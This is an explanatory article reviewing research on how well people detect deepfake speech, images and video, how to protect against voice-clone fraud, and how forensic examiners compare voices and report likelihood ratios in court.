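Ana and Ben, the invented listeners, each caught 80 of 100 fakes. Ana also suspected 10 of 100 real clips, so her precision is 80/90 and her F1 is 0.84. Ben suspected 60 of the real clips, so his precision is 80/140 and his F1 is 0.67. Ben's F1 is lower because he wrongly suspected more real clips, but F1 also depends on how many of the clips are fake, and it doesn't count the real clips that a listener correctly accepts.

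If the full spoofs are scored on their own, there can be no false alarms, so precision is always 1 and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of spoofs caught. The scores Malinka and colleagues give for two forensic examiners on the same recordings fit this formula. If the formula also holds for the 82 listeners, they caught about 85% of the YourTTS sentences and only 32% of the ElevenLabs ones.

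This result is worse than 0.48 might suggest. Someone who tossed a coin for each sentence would catch half of the clones and score 0.67. The listeners scored lower because they took most of the cloned sentences for real, calling only 32% synthetic. They may have had poor sensitivity to the difference, a bias towards answering "real", or both. Calculating their sensitivity (d′) requires their false-alarm rate, which Malinka and colleagues don't give. If they had also called 32% of the genuine sentences synthetic, d′ would be zero.

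Guessing gives a lower score on the partial spoofs. Only a quarter of the sentences are synthetic, so someone tossing a coin would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.33. The listeners' 0.29 with ElevenLabs is slightly below that. The difference between 0.48 and 0.29 therefore doesn't by itself show that partial spoofs are much harder to spot. The fall from 0.90 to 0.29 is meaningful, because the mix of sentences was the same for both generators.

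Part of the drop may also come from comparing a free research system, YourTTS, with a commercial product, ElevenLabs, rather than from two years of progress. A commercial product from 2022 might have fooled more people than YourTTS did.

Speakers of languages other than English also struggle to spot fake speech. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) tested 54 native listeners on Spanish and Japanese. The listeners were right 59.11% of the time and did better in their own language.

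### Do people trust real recordings less than before?

Müller and Choong worry more about the rise in false alarms than about missed fakes. If people routinely doubt authentic recordings, a reporter's tape or a relative's voicemail loses some of its value as evidence, even when nobody has faked anything. That danger is real, but the 8.6 points are weaker evidence than they seem that distrust has grown since 2021.

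False alarms can rise without any change in public attitudes. Lavan and colleagues saw them double when clones replaced the invented voices. Acceptance of the same 40 real recordings fell by 19 points, more than twice the change between the two games. Attitudes had no time to shift, because they collected all the data for both experiments on one day, 8 October 2024. Lavan and colleagues suspect that listeners second-guess themselves when all the voices sound convincing. Better fakes in the 2026 game would have had the same effect.

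The mix of clips may matter as well. Müller and Choong describe a game in which each clip is equally likely to be real or fake. But accuracy in 2026 was 71.2% for fakes, 64.1% for real clips and 68.7% overall, which is possible only if real clips made up about 35% of the judgments. In the sample of 100 judgments that Hugging Face displays, 25 are of real clips. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

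If players heard nearly two fakes for every real clip, they had good reason to say "fake" when in doubt. A player with a sensitivity of 0.92 who knew this mix would be most accurate with a response bias of about −0.66. That player would call 58% of the real clips fake and still get 71% of all answers right. The actual players' bias was only −0.10, so even a vague sense of the mix could explain all of that bias. The overall figures for 2021 are too close together to tell whether that game had the same problem.

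Listeners in two other studies leaned towards answering "real" rather than "fake". The bias was slight in Barrington and colleagues' study (c is about +0.09) and stronger in Lavan's when listeners were judging clones.

In these studies, when people know that some of the clips are synthetic and many of the fakes are good, they reject about a third of the real ones: 33% in Barrington's study, 38% in Lavan's first test of clones and 36% in the 2026 game. It is much less certain whether this share has risen in five years, or what share people would doubt in daily life, when nobody has asked them to look for fakes.

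### Images and video

For still images, the decline seems to have gone further. Barrington and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. Lavan and colleagues describe an effect called hyperrealism, in which people judge generated faces to be human more often than real ones. In that research, people judged only about half of the real faces to be human. Lavan's team looked for the same effect in voices and found it only in individual pairs of speaker and clone.

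A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants. As Müller and Choong summarise it, people were right 55.5% of the time across all media and did best with audio, at 62%. *Detecting the Undetectable* (Amirkhani, Stevens and colleagues), a review of 13 listening studies, seems to contradict this by describing audio as the hardest medium. It relies on two projects that each tested several media within one design. One covered 3,002 people in several countries. The other used political speeches, which people judged less accurately from sound alone than from video with sound.

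The two findings can both be true. A meta-analysis compares audio from some studies with images from others, so its ranking depends partly on which generators the researchers chose. The study of political speeches kept the speeches the same, but it compared a voice alone with a voice plus a moving face, and the face gives viewers a second place to notice a fault. Neither comparison shows that fakes are harder to spot in one medium in general.

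Results for video vary the most. Barrington and colleagues mention studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with talking heads, and the one on political speeches, in which they were right at least 80% of the time. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports a newer test in which 200 people watched 60 videos each. The half who saw YouTube clips were right 74.3% of the time, and the half who saw home recordings of everyday activities were right 78.4% of the time. Their mistakes were mostly fakes that they took for real, so these viewers showed no sign of distrusting real video.

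Postiglione and colleagues also combined the ratings of the people who had seen the same video, about six on average, giving more weight to the more accurate viewers. Accuracy rose to 89% for the YouTube clips and 93% for the home recordings. This suggests that one viewer often sees faults that another misses. Combining ratings doesn't help when nobody notices the faults, so it would probably improve listeners' detection of Lavan's clones much less.

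The fakes among the home recordings came from publicly available software that replaces a face in a real video and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Such results don't show how well people recognise video that AI has generated from scratch, or that fake video will remain detectable for longer than fake speech.

### Why there is no single half-life

It would be useful to know how long it takes for people's sensitivity to fall by half. One can try to work this out by assuming that d′ shrinks by the same proportion every year, as radioactivity does. If it goes from d₀ to d₁ in t years, then:

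half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(d₀/d₁)

With the 2021 game as the starting point, at a d′ of 1.21, the answer depends almost entirely on which later study supplies the end point:

| Later test | Sensitivity (d′) | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 138 generators of many kinds, 2025–2026 | 0.92 | About 11 years |
| ElevenLabs clones, ordinary recordings, 2024 | 0.73 | About 4 years |
| ElevenLabs clones, cleaned single sentences, 2024 | 0.10 | About 11 months |

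The last figure is also very uncertain. A d′ of 0.10 is statistically compatible with zero, which would make the half-life meaningless, and with about 0.22, which would make the half-life 16 months. The invented voices that Lavan and colleagues tested on the same day had a d′ of 1.30, a little higher than in 2021, so by that measure there was no decline.

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily by year in older studies either. Among those reviewed by Amirkhani and colleagues, it was 37% in a 2021 study of German speech and 73% in a 2023 study of English and Mandarin. Differences in speakers, recordings and generators easily affect accuracy more than a couple of years of progress in speech synthesis.

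Better experiments could reduce this noise, but there would still be two rates to measure, one for the best generator available and one for the mix of synthetic speech that people actually hear. The best generator can improve abruptly when a company releases a new model, and a forger can start using it the same day. The mix changes as people move from old software to new, which may take years and depends on things like price and ease of use.

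A change in the mix of generators can make fakes harder to catch even if no generator improves. Suppose that 20% of the fakes in circulation come from commercial services and 80% from sequence-to-sequence models. At the hit rates Müller and Choong measured, people would catch 72.6% of them. If the shares were reversed, they would catch 64.1%. Conversely, when a cheap and mediocre generator becomes popular, the average fake gets easier to spot, though the best ones are as good as before.

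None of these studies sampled the fakes that reach people by phone or on social media. Müller and Choong took theirs largely from research collections, where a little-used generator may count for as much as one with millions of users. Their average probably overstates how well the victim of a planned fraud would detect a fake, since a fraudster can choose the tool and discard bad clips. The tests of commercial clones are closer to that case, and they put sensitivity somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7. But those clones date from 2024, so the tests can't show how well people would do against the services on sale at the end of 2026.

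## Do training, familiarity or suspicion help in real situations?

Nearly everyone in these tests was listening to strangers and knew that some of the voices were fake. Someone who answers the phone may know the caller well, or may have learned at work how to spot a clone, but usually isn't thinking about fakes. Training and familiarity seem to help somewhat. Expecting a fake matters much more, because people who don't expect one tend to ignore faults they can hear.

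### Training and practice

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hearing a few fakes first makes people better at spotting others. Its 529 participants judged speech in English or Mandarin. About half first heard five clips labelled as synthetic, and the rest did a short writing task. The researchers weighted each answer by the listener's confidence, so a correct answer given with 88% confidence scored 0.88 and a wrong one 0.12. The examples raised the average score by 3.84 percentage points.

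This score mixes correctness with confidence, so it doesn't mean that people gave 3.84 more correct answers in every hundred. A more direct measure is the chance that a random fake gets a more suspicious rating than a random real clip, which is 50% for someone guessing. Among people who judged one clip at a time, it was 73.8% without the examples and 75.5% with them. The test was also favourable, because in each language the examples and the later fakes came from the same generator and imitated the same woman. Five examples would probably help even less against a generator the listener had never heard.

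Practice without feedback didn't help Mai and colleagues' participants, who did no better on the last question than on the first. Replaying a clip made no difference either. In the 2026 game, which revealed the answer after every clip, players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than fifteen. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds.

Some of those four points may have come from better players staying longer, since the number of players fell from 1,768 to 136 by round 50. Players may also have learned to answer "fake" more often without getting better at hearing the difference, which would have raised their scores because most of the clips were fake. That habit would lead to more mistakes on a phone line where almost every caller is human.

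Müller and Choong did not test separately whether the gain carries over to generators that players had not heard. The average player heard about 13 fakes from a pool of 138 generators, so most of those fakes must have come from a generator new to that player. This suggests players weren't just learning the quirks of one system. But the clips came from the same few collections throughout, and players could have learned to recognise those. A better experiment would train people on some generators, then test them without feedback on others, with real recordings from a new source.

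Courses that teach people to listen for specific faults have had modest results. Sun and colleagues describe one for undergraduates that covered pitch, pauses, breathing, the bursts in sounds such as "p" and "t", and overall sound quality. Afterwards, students gave fewer "unsure" answers and correctly classified more of the clips they had been unsure about. Some of that gain is automatic, since anyone who guesses instead of answering "unsure" will be right about half the time. Teaching people to look for faults can also raise false alarms. Mai and colleagues cite a study of faces in which examples and advice about typical errors improved detection, but people also rejected more real photographs.

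### Cues that people use

Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, had 1,212 Americans judge 20 clips each and explain their answers. Prosody, such as a flat tone or an odd rhythm, was the most common kind of reason, at 22%. Over a third of the reasons were only general impressions that the voice sounded "robotic" or "natural".

Many people had outdated ideas of what computers can do. Several thought an accent proved that a speaker was human, and one wrote, "I don't think a computer can mimic a speech disorder." Another took audible breathing in a synthetic clip as a sign of a person. Some relied on laughter or a second voice in the background, which a forger can easily add. Others heard distortion in a fake but attributed it to a filter or a bad recording.

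Warren and colleagues conclude that people are easily misled by breathing and a generally human sound, and do better when they notice sentence mistakes, odd speed or poor quality. This result comes partly from how the researchers sorted the answers. Someone who writes that a clip "sounded natural" has almost certainly called it human, so if the clip is fake, the answer is almost certainly wrong. The result doesn't show how often natural-sounding clips are fake.

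A cue that worked on their clips may also fail on others. Their clips came from research collections from about 2021, whereas Bhatti and colleagues wrote the same hesitations into human and synthetic scam calls. Most of Bhatti's listeners judged six of the eight synthetic clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be synthetic, often with moderate to high confidence. Mai and colleagues' participants mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether they were right or wrong, so people can evidently name plausible cues without being able to use them.

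### Knowing the speaker or the language

It seems natural that people would be harder to fool with a voice they know. *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) had 200 people listen to pairs of clips and say whether both came from the same person. The researchers cloned each speaker's voice from 30 seconds of speech using SV2TTS, a free tool of the time.

| Speaker | Said "different people" for a real clip and a clone | Said "different people" for two real clips |
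|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 50.0% | 0% |
| Heard beforehand for 30–120 seconds | 50.3% | 12.9% |
| Famous | 79.9% | 6.9% |

Listeners rejected far more clones of famous people, but hearing a stranger's voice for a minute or two did not help. The only famous speakers were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, and listeners were asked who was speaking, so they may have noticed a poor likeness rather than a fault in the synthesis. Newer clones sound closer to the real voice, and listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study mostly accepted them as the same person. Neither study tested current clones of the listeners' own friends or relatives, which matter most in family-emergency scams.

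Warren and colleagues' participants were right 81% of the time with a collection of celebrity voices and 65% with a collection based on one unknown woman. This is weak evidence that familiarity helps, because every celebrity clone came from SV2TTS, whose output may have been easier to detect.

A genuine recording for comparison helps more. When Mai and colleagues played a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence, people picked out the fake 85.6% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, since the listener only has to decide which sounds more fake. Signal detection theory predicts the proportion of correct choices:

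proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. People who judged single clips had a d′ of about 1.07, which predicts 78%. Hearing the same words in both versions therefore seems to have helped more than the easier task alone would explain. But someone on the phone rarely has a genuine recording of the caller saying the same sentence.

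Knowing the language helps less consistently. Mai and colleagues found no significant difference between English and Mandarin. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, gave 85 people pairs of clips in Czech and Slovak. Czech speakers were right about 91% of the time and Slovak speakers about 84%, whichever language they heard, so listening to their native language made no difference. Equipment may have mattered more, as people using headphones scored 91.5% and those using loudspeakers 80.7%.

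Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better with spontaneous than with scripted speech, but Bhatti's results suggest this advantage may disappear when a forger scripts the hesitations.

### Listeners who don't expect a fake

Malinka and colleagues also report an experiment with people who didn't know they might hear a fake. The experiment comes from a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech* (Prudký, 2023).

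In one experiment, thirty-one people thought they were testing the convenience of voice messages. Each received five WhatsApp messages from one narrator. Each message contained three statements about a country, and participants had to reply with the false one. One message was a clone of the narrator's voice. Twelve people who worked with deepfakes rated the clone 3.0 out of 5 on average, so it wasn't especially good. The instructions asked participants to report anything unusual, but nobody reacted to the clone. One person asked for a repeat and then just answered the question.

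In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned that message's poorer sound, but only one described a specific sign of a fake. When the researchers revealed that one message was synthetic, 30 of the 31 people (96.8%) picked it out. Four of them also picked genuine messages, so 26 people (83.9%) identified only the fake. Most said it sounded different from the other messages, and it might have been harder to judge without four genuine ones for comparison. Still, almost everyone could hear a difference, and nobody had acted on it. About a third said that a fraudulent recording hadn't occurred to them. They had concentrated on the facts and thought poor sound was normal.

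None of the 31 participants reacted, even though 26 had heard of deepfakes. The sample is small, so this result is statistically compatible with a true reaction rate of up to about 9%. Participants also had little reason to be careful, since nobody asked them for money.

Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students on Zoom with the cameras off. One of the two interviewers spoke only through clips of a cloned voice, and used them to ask the students to open a website and give their student ID numbers. All 14 complied, and none voiced any suspicion. The clips were made with SV2TTS, whose clones people had rejected in 50–80% of the survey pairs.

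Ten of the students had heard beforehand that this interviewer was ill, which gave them an innocent explanation for the odd voice. The other four said afterwards that something had seemed off. One hadn't wanted to insult the interviewer by mentioning it. Another student found the voice weird but went along with it because the student trusted both interviewers. Familiarity with a person can therefore also make a fake more effective.

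These experiments suggest that a warning helps, but a more alarming warning may not add much. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some of their 47 listeners that an attacker was targeting users of a platform, and others that they were evaluating a promising technology. Those who heard about the attacker marked 1.9 percentage points less of the synthetic speech, with a margin of error of about nine points. Randomly labeling clips "This originates from a verified source" had no clear effect on accuracy either. The researchers told all the listeners to mark artificial passages, so the study can't show how people behave without a warning.

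### When fakes are rare

In terms of signal detection theory, the people in the Brno experiment had a very high threshold for suspicion. That isn't necessarily foolish when fakes are rare. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one call in 1,000 comes from a clone, and that a listener has the average rates from the 2026 game, 71.2% for hits and 35.9% for false alarms. In a million calls, this listener would catch 712 of the 1,000 clones and miss 288, but would also suspect 358,641 genuine callers. The proportion of suspected calls that really are fake is:

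(0.001 × 0.712) / (0.001 × 0.712 + 0.999 × 0.359) ≈ 0.002

So only about 0.2% of the calls the listener judges fake are actually fake, twice the 0.1% rate among all calls. Someone who never suspected any call would be correct about 99.9% of the time. For half of the suspected calls to be fake at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, which would require a d′ of about 3.75, compared with 0.92 in the game.

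These rates come from people who were looking for fakes. Hardly anybody would suspect over a third of the people who phone them, so in ordinary life both false alarms and hits are probably much lower. Clones are also presumably more common among callers who urgently ask for money than among callers in general. With the same listener, the chances look like this:

| Share of calls from clones (invented) | Chance of a clone if the listener says "fake" | Chance of a clone if the listener says "real" |
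|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.045% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 10% |

If one in five urgent requests comes from a cloned voice, a call that sounds real still has a 10% chance of being fake, which is far too high for someone about to send their savings.

### Advice to listen for glitches

Telling people to listen for glitches may make them more alert, but it also gives them reasons to distrust bad phone lines and unusual speakers. Warren and colleagues give the example of a bank that trains its call-centre staff to rely on audio artifacts. The staff might miss fewer fakes but turn away more real customers. Müller and Choong want public campaigns to address excessive suspicion as well as detection.

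Malinka and colleagues suggest listening to a recording twice, first for its content and then for its sound. This fits their experiment, in which people noticed much more once they paid attention to the sound. Listening twice would be practical for a voice message but not for a live call, and it wouldn't help with a clone that has no audible faults. A glitch is a good reason to check who is calling, but the check is still worthwhile without one.

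Someone who gets a suspicious call can hang up and dial a number they already had, perhaps from their own contacts or the back of a bank card. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the new call goes to the real person or bank. The method fails if the number came from the fraudster or if the fraudster has taken over the line. It also doesn't help if nobody answers, and a fraudster may claim to have lost the phone. None of the experiments described here measured how often calling back prevents fraud, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above.

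If the rule were to call back only when suspicious, people in the position of the Brno participants wouldn't call back. A better rule would be to call back whenever someone asks for money, a password or a change of bank details, however normal the voice sounds. In the example of a million calls, this would cover the 288 clones that the listener missed, provided those calls included such a request. It would also spare people the awkwardness of accusing a caller of sounding fake, since the check would be routine.

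Wenger and colleagues suggest asking the caller to turn on video or answer a verbal challenge. Video still leaves people relying on their perception. Malinka and colleagues describe a finance worker in Hong Kong who was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but transferred $25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of several colleagues. A question that only the real person can answer is a better check, as long as the answer isn't on social media. For sensitive transactions, Malinka and colleagues recommend double authentication, a second confirmation of identity that could be a code sent to a registered device.

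People can rarely call back to verify a clip of a politician that is circulating online. For such material, Malinka and colleagues advise people to find the original and look for coverage by a source they trust.

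## How do forensic examiners compare voices?

If the police have recorded a ransom call and a suspect denies making it, they may ask for a forensic voice comparison, in which an expert compares the disputed recording with recordings of a known speaker. Morrison and Thompson's *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* describes a common case in which the disputed recording is an intercepted phone call and the known one is a police interview. The expert's job is to help the court decide who was speaking. For most of the field's history, examiners could assume that the disputed recording contained a person's speech and not synthetic speech.

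### Why a voice is not like a fingerprint

Unlike fingerprints, which hardly change, a person's speech varies even when they repeat the same sentence. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on this variation. In a flight simulator, people spoke higher and louder as their mental load increased. Adults talk to babies with a higher and livelier pitch. Emotion, tiredness, illness and dehydration can alter a voice for a few hours or days. Other changes take years. In Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, her vowels moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Speakers can also disguise their voices by whispering, speaking in falsetto or putting on an accent, although anatomy and habit limit how far they can go.

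The phone line and the room can add further differences. A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019, *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*). The first formant of "ee" or "oo" can lie so close to the lower limit that the line distorts it. The fundamental frequency lies below the limit, but software can still calculate it from the spacing of the overtones. If the police interview took place in a small room with hard walls, the recording also has echoes that the phone call lacks.

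Different people's voices also overlap in their features. Suppose one man's average pitch ranges from 95 to 125 hertz across recordings, and another man's from 110 to 140. A recording with an average pitch of 115 hertz could come from either man. A feature is useful for telling people apart if it varies much more between people than within one person, and average pitch is only moderately good by that standard. Combining many features helps a great deal, but Yang and colleagues find no evidence that any combination gives each person a stable and unique pattern. US federal law nevertheless lists a "voice print" among its examples of "unique biometric data".

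### Trained listening

The oldest method is listening. An examiner trained in phonetics plays short stretches of the two recordings one after the other and notes how each speaker pronounces particular vowels and consonants, how the intonation moves, and whether the voice is breathy, creaky or harsh. Hesitations can help too. The *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024) from OSAC, a US body that drafts forensic science standards, mentions pauses, breaths, "uh" and "um", and unfinished sentences.

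Listening is particularly good for ruling people out. If the speaker in one recording has a Glasgow accent and the speaker in the other has a London accent, they are probably different people, since few people are fluent in two dialects. Examiners can also judge voice quality by ear when a recording is too poor for most acoustic measurements of it. However, they have to decide whether a difference is too large for one speaker, and how unusual a shared feature is. Most examiners probably decide this from experience, with only the two recordings to work from.

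Examiners can partly check this judgment with a procedure called blind grouping. One examiner cuts up the two recordings, along with recordings of other people who sound similar, and gives the unlabelled pieces to a colleague, who sorts them by speaker without knowing how many speakers there are. If the colleague mixes up the people whose identities are known, the court has reason to doubt the rest of the sorting. The procedure works only if neither background noise nor the topic of conversation reveals which pieces belong together.

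### Spectrograms and the "voiceprint"

During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories studied whether spectrograms could identify enemy radio operators. Their classified 1944 report used the term "voice print" cautiously. As Yang and colleagues recount, the researchers knew that emotion, equipment and disguise could change a spectrogram. They proposed measuring how common each characteristic was, because a match on a common characteristic is weaker evidence than a match on a rare one. There is no sign that anyone tested the procedure successfully.

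Lawrence Kersta, who also worked at Bell, made the idea famous in 1962 with a much simpler method. His examiners placed spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and matched them by eye, without listening. According to OSAC, the examiners were high-school students with a week's training. Kersta reported that they were right 99.65% of the time.

The test was easier than real casework because the right speaker was always among the candidates, so the students never had to consider that the voice might belong to somebody else. The recordings also dated from the same period, which reduced how much each speaker's voice varied.

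A spectrogram shows one utterance, not the anatomy that produced it. A cold or a different telephone changes the spectrogram, so the examiner has to decide by eye whether a difference comes from these conditions or from a different speaker. Later examiners also listened to the recordings, but this decision remained subjective. OSAC describes voiceprinting as discredited, though speech scientists still use spectrograms for other purposes.

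### Measuring speech sounds

In the acoustic-phonetic method, the examiner measures some of the same properties that a trained listener would describe. The examiner typically starts by finding every clear "ee" in both recordings and marking where each begins and ends. Software then estimates the formants, and the examiner corrects the errors. The examiner can also average the formants over the whole recording or follow their movement through each vowel. OSAC notes that including this movement has improved results in many studies, because speakers differ in how they get from one sound to the next.

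Examiners usually calculate the average and standard deviation of the fundamental frequency over the recording. The average shows how high the voice is, and the standard deviation shows how melodic it is. Both depend on the situation, so a suspect who mumbles in a police interview and shouts on the phone will probably have a higher average on the phone.

Two examiners may use the same measurements differently. One plots the formants, looks at how far the points from the two recordings overlap, and forms an opinion. The other enters the measurements into a statistical model. The first examiner's report may contain just as many numbers, but only the second examiner's conclusion follows from the measurements by a fixed rule.

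### Automatic speaker recognition

Automatic systems usually measure speech without identifying the individual sounds. Every 10 milliseconds, the software describes the spectrum of a 20-millisecond slice of speech with about 14 numbers, called mel frequency cepstral coefficients. It commonly also calculates how fast each number is changing and how fast that rate is changing, for a total of about 42 numbers per slice, or some 250,000 for a minute of speech.

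A neural network then condenses these into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length for every recording. Developers train the network to tell many speakers apart, so two recordings of one person should get similar embeddings. The cosine is a simple measure of this similarity. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

An embedding contains information about more than the speaker's identity, so it isn't the voiceprint that Kersta was looking for. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could recover words, the recording channel and the length of the clip from embeddings. A change of microphone or a shout can also change a person's embedding, sometimes enough to make the comparison unreliable.

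The resulting score also has no meaning by itself. A cosine of 0.6 might be common among strangers in one set of recordings and rare in another. Calibration converts scores into statements about the strength of evidence, using pairs of recordings for which the examiner knows whether the speakers are the same. A standard method, logistic regression, fits a straight line:

log₁₀(LR) = a + b × score

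An examiner can convert the similarity score for two recordings into a likelihood ratio (LR), a measure of the strength of evidence, with the formula log10(LR) = a + b × score. The examiner finds a and b by fitting the formula to pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. If the fit gives a = −4 and b = 10 (invented values), a score of 0.6 becomes an LR of 100. If the disputed call is noisy, the examiner can recalibrate with equally noisy pairs. Noise tends to lower the scores, even for pairs from one speaker, so a might rise to −3, and with b unchanged the same score would then give an LR of 1,000.

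Human judgment also matters in automatic comparison. The examiner decides which parts of the recording contain the right speaker and which other recordings are similar enough to the case to use for calibration. Some examiners report the system's likelihood ratio directly, while others combine it with what they heard and measured. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice* describes how one group prepared to combine software with human experts' work in its cases.

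### Weighing similarity against typicality

Suppose the average pitch in two recordings differs by only 5 hertz. How strongly this suggests that the same person is speaking in both depends on how many other people have a similar pitch. The similarity is weak evidence if both voices are near 120 hertz, which is typical for a man, and much stronger evidence if both are near 70 hertz, which is rare.

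The likelihood ratio takes both considerations into account:

LR = p(findings | same speaker) / p(findings | different speaker)

The vertical bar means "if". The top of the fraction measures similarity, or how probable the findings would be if the known speaker had produced the disputed recording. The bottom measures typicality, or how probable the same findings would be if someone else from the relevant population had produced the recording. An LR above 1 supports the hypothesis that the known speaker produced it, and an LR below 1 supports the hypothesis that someone else did.

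Morrison and Enzinger give an example with simulated data. The disputed voice has an average pitch of 99 hertz. Based on 100 recordings of the known speaker, the probability that his average pitch lies between 90 and 100 hertz is 0.0360. Based on recordings of 1,000 other men, the probability is 0.0066. The likelihood ratio is 0.0360/0.0066, or 5.45, so a pitch in this range is about five and a half times as probable if the known speaker made the call as if another man did.

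The choice of a 10-hertz range was arbitrary, however. With a range of 5 hertz, the LR falls to 3.57, and with 1 hertz it falls to 3.00. Very narrow ranges contain too few recordings for reliable estimates. Morrison and Enzinger therefore fit a bell curve to each group and divide the height of the known speaker's curve at 99 hertz by the height of the population's curve, which gives an LR of 3.12. They then shift one curve at a time:

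| Change to the example | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Population average 10 hertz higher (disputed voice less typical) | 6.68 |
| Population average 10 hertz lower (disputed voice more typical) | 1.88 |
| Known speaker's average 10 hertz higher (voices more similar) | 4.12 |
| Known speaker's average 10 hertz lower (voices less similar) | 0.99 |

The two recordings are as similar in the second and third rows as in the first, but the strength of the evidence doubles in one and nearly halves in the other. An examiner who reports only that two voices "match" leaves out this difference.

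The examiner also has to decide whom to include in the relevant population. Morrison and Thompson give the example of a disputed recording in which a man clearly speaks English with a Boston accent. The relevant population would be other men from Boston. Dropping the "r" in "car" would be rare in a sample of Americans in general, so using that sample would make the LR exaggerate the evidence against any particular Bostonian. The suspect's age shouldn't narrow the population, because nobody knows the age of the person on the disputed recording.

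### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

A court wants to know how probable it is that the suspect spoke, and the LR alone can't provide that. It shows how far the voice evidence should change whatever the court believed beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the suspect spoke, given the findings, is

p(same | findings) = p(findings | same) × p(same) / p(findings)

The formula for a different speaker has the same form. Dividing one by the other removes p(findings) and leaves

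posterior odds = LR × prior odds

The odds that the suspect was the speaker are called the prior odds before the court hears the voice evidence and the posterior odds afterwards.

Morrison and Enzinger imagine a crime on an island with 101 inhabitants. If each of them is equally likely to have made the recording, the prior odds that the defendant made it are 1 to 100. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises those odds to 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8%. Someone who misreads the likelihood ratio as odds of 5 to 1 that the defendant was the speaker would put the probability at 83%.

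This misreading, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is easy to make because the two statements sound so alike. "The findings are five times as probable if the defendant spoke" is about the findings. "It is five times as probable that the defendant spoke as that somebody else did" is about the defendant, and it follows from the first statement only if the prior odds were even. The error can be serious with strong evidence too. Here is what an LR of 1,000 would mean in three invented cases, assuming that all the possible speakers were equally likely beforehand:

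| Other possible speakers | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The examiner's work and the likelihood ratio are the same in all three cases. In the last one, the police would need other evidence, such as phone records, to make a convincing case.

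An LR also compares only the two hypotheses that the examiner chose. If the alternative is that another person from Boston was speaking naturally, the LR doesn't cover the possibility that somebody used a voice clone of the suspect.

### Other ways of reporting a conclusion

Many examiners report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. This is easy to understand, but it means the examiner makes a decision that belongs to the court. An identification amounts to a 100% probability that the two voices are the same person's, and if the court took that literally, even a perfect alibi couldn't outweigh it.

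Other examiners give a posterior probability, such as a 95% chance that the suspect was the speaker. This requires them to assume prior odds, perhaps without noticing. If two examiners both find an LR of 100, one who starts from even odds will report 99%, while one who starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 will report 9%. The difference comes entirely from the prior odds, not from the recordings. If an examiner bases the prior odds on other evidence, such as a witness's testimony, the court may count that evidence twice.

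In 2007, British practitioners proposed a two-stage method, now known as the UK framework. The examiner first decided whether the two recordings were consistent with one speaker, and if so, rated their shared features on a five-step scale from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". The method did account for how typical the shared features were, but a pair that barely passed the first stage got a very different report from a pair that barely failed, although the evidence was almost the same. The framework also had no rule for combining a rating such as "highly distinctive" with the other evidence in a trial. Its main developers had abandoned it by 2015.

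Most British forensic phoneticians now use support statements, which express how strongly the findings support one explanation over the other. Verbal likelihood ratio scales are similar, with each phrase standing for a range of numerical ratios. For example, an examiner might write that the findings are "much more probable" if the suspect was the speaker. People interpret such phrases differently, so a juror may take "much more probable" to mean a number far outside the intended range.

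Gold and French (2019), in *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons*, argue that numerical LRs for overall conclusions are a remote prospect. Examiners would need reference recordings for every regional, social and ethnic variety of every language, which would go out of date as accents change. Morrison, who has long campaigned for LRs, wants examiners to calculate them from data and test the whole system under the conditions of the case. Both sides have a professional stake. Morrison works as a forensic consultant, and French's laboratory was the first in Britain to adopt support statements and encouraged others to follow.

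Missing data is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking number, but a verbal conclusion is no safer, because an examiner who calls a feature unusual is also estimating how many people have it, without showing the estimate. It seems best to use words when the data are poor and explain what they are based on, but a number is easier for the other side to check when suitable data exist.

### What examiners do today

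Forensic examiners' methods vary widely. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, received 91 responses from 69 countries to a survey published in 2016. By Morrison and Enzinger's count, 44 of the respondents had access to speaker identification. Of these, 25 combined listening with acoustic measurement and subjective judgment, 21 used spectrograms, with or without listening, and 20 used automatic systems under human supervision. Many used more than one method. Comparing spectrograms was the most common approach in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America, although speech scientists had rejected it decades earlier.

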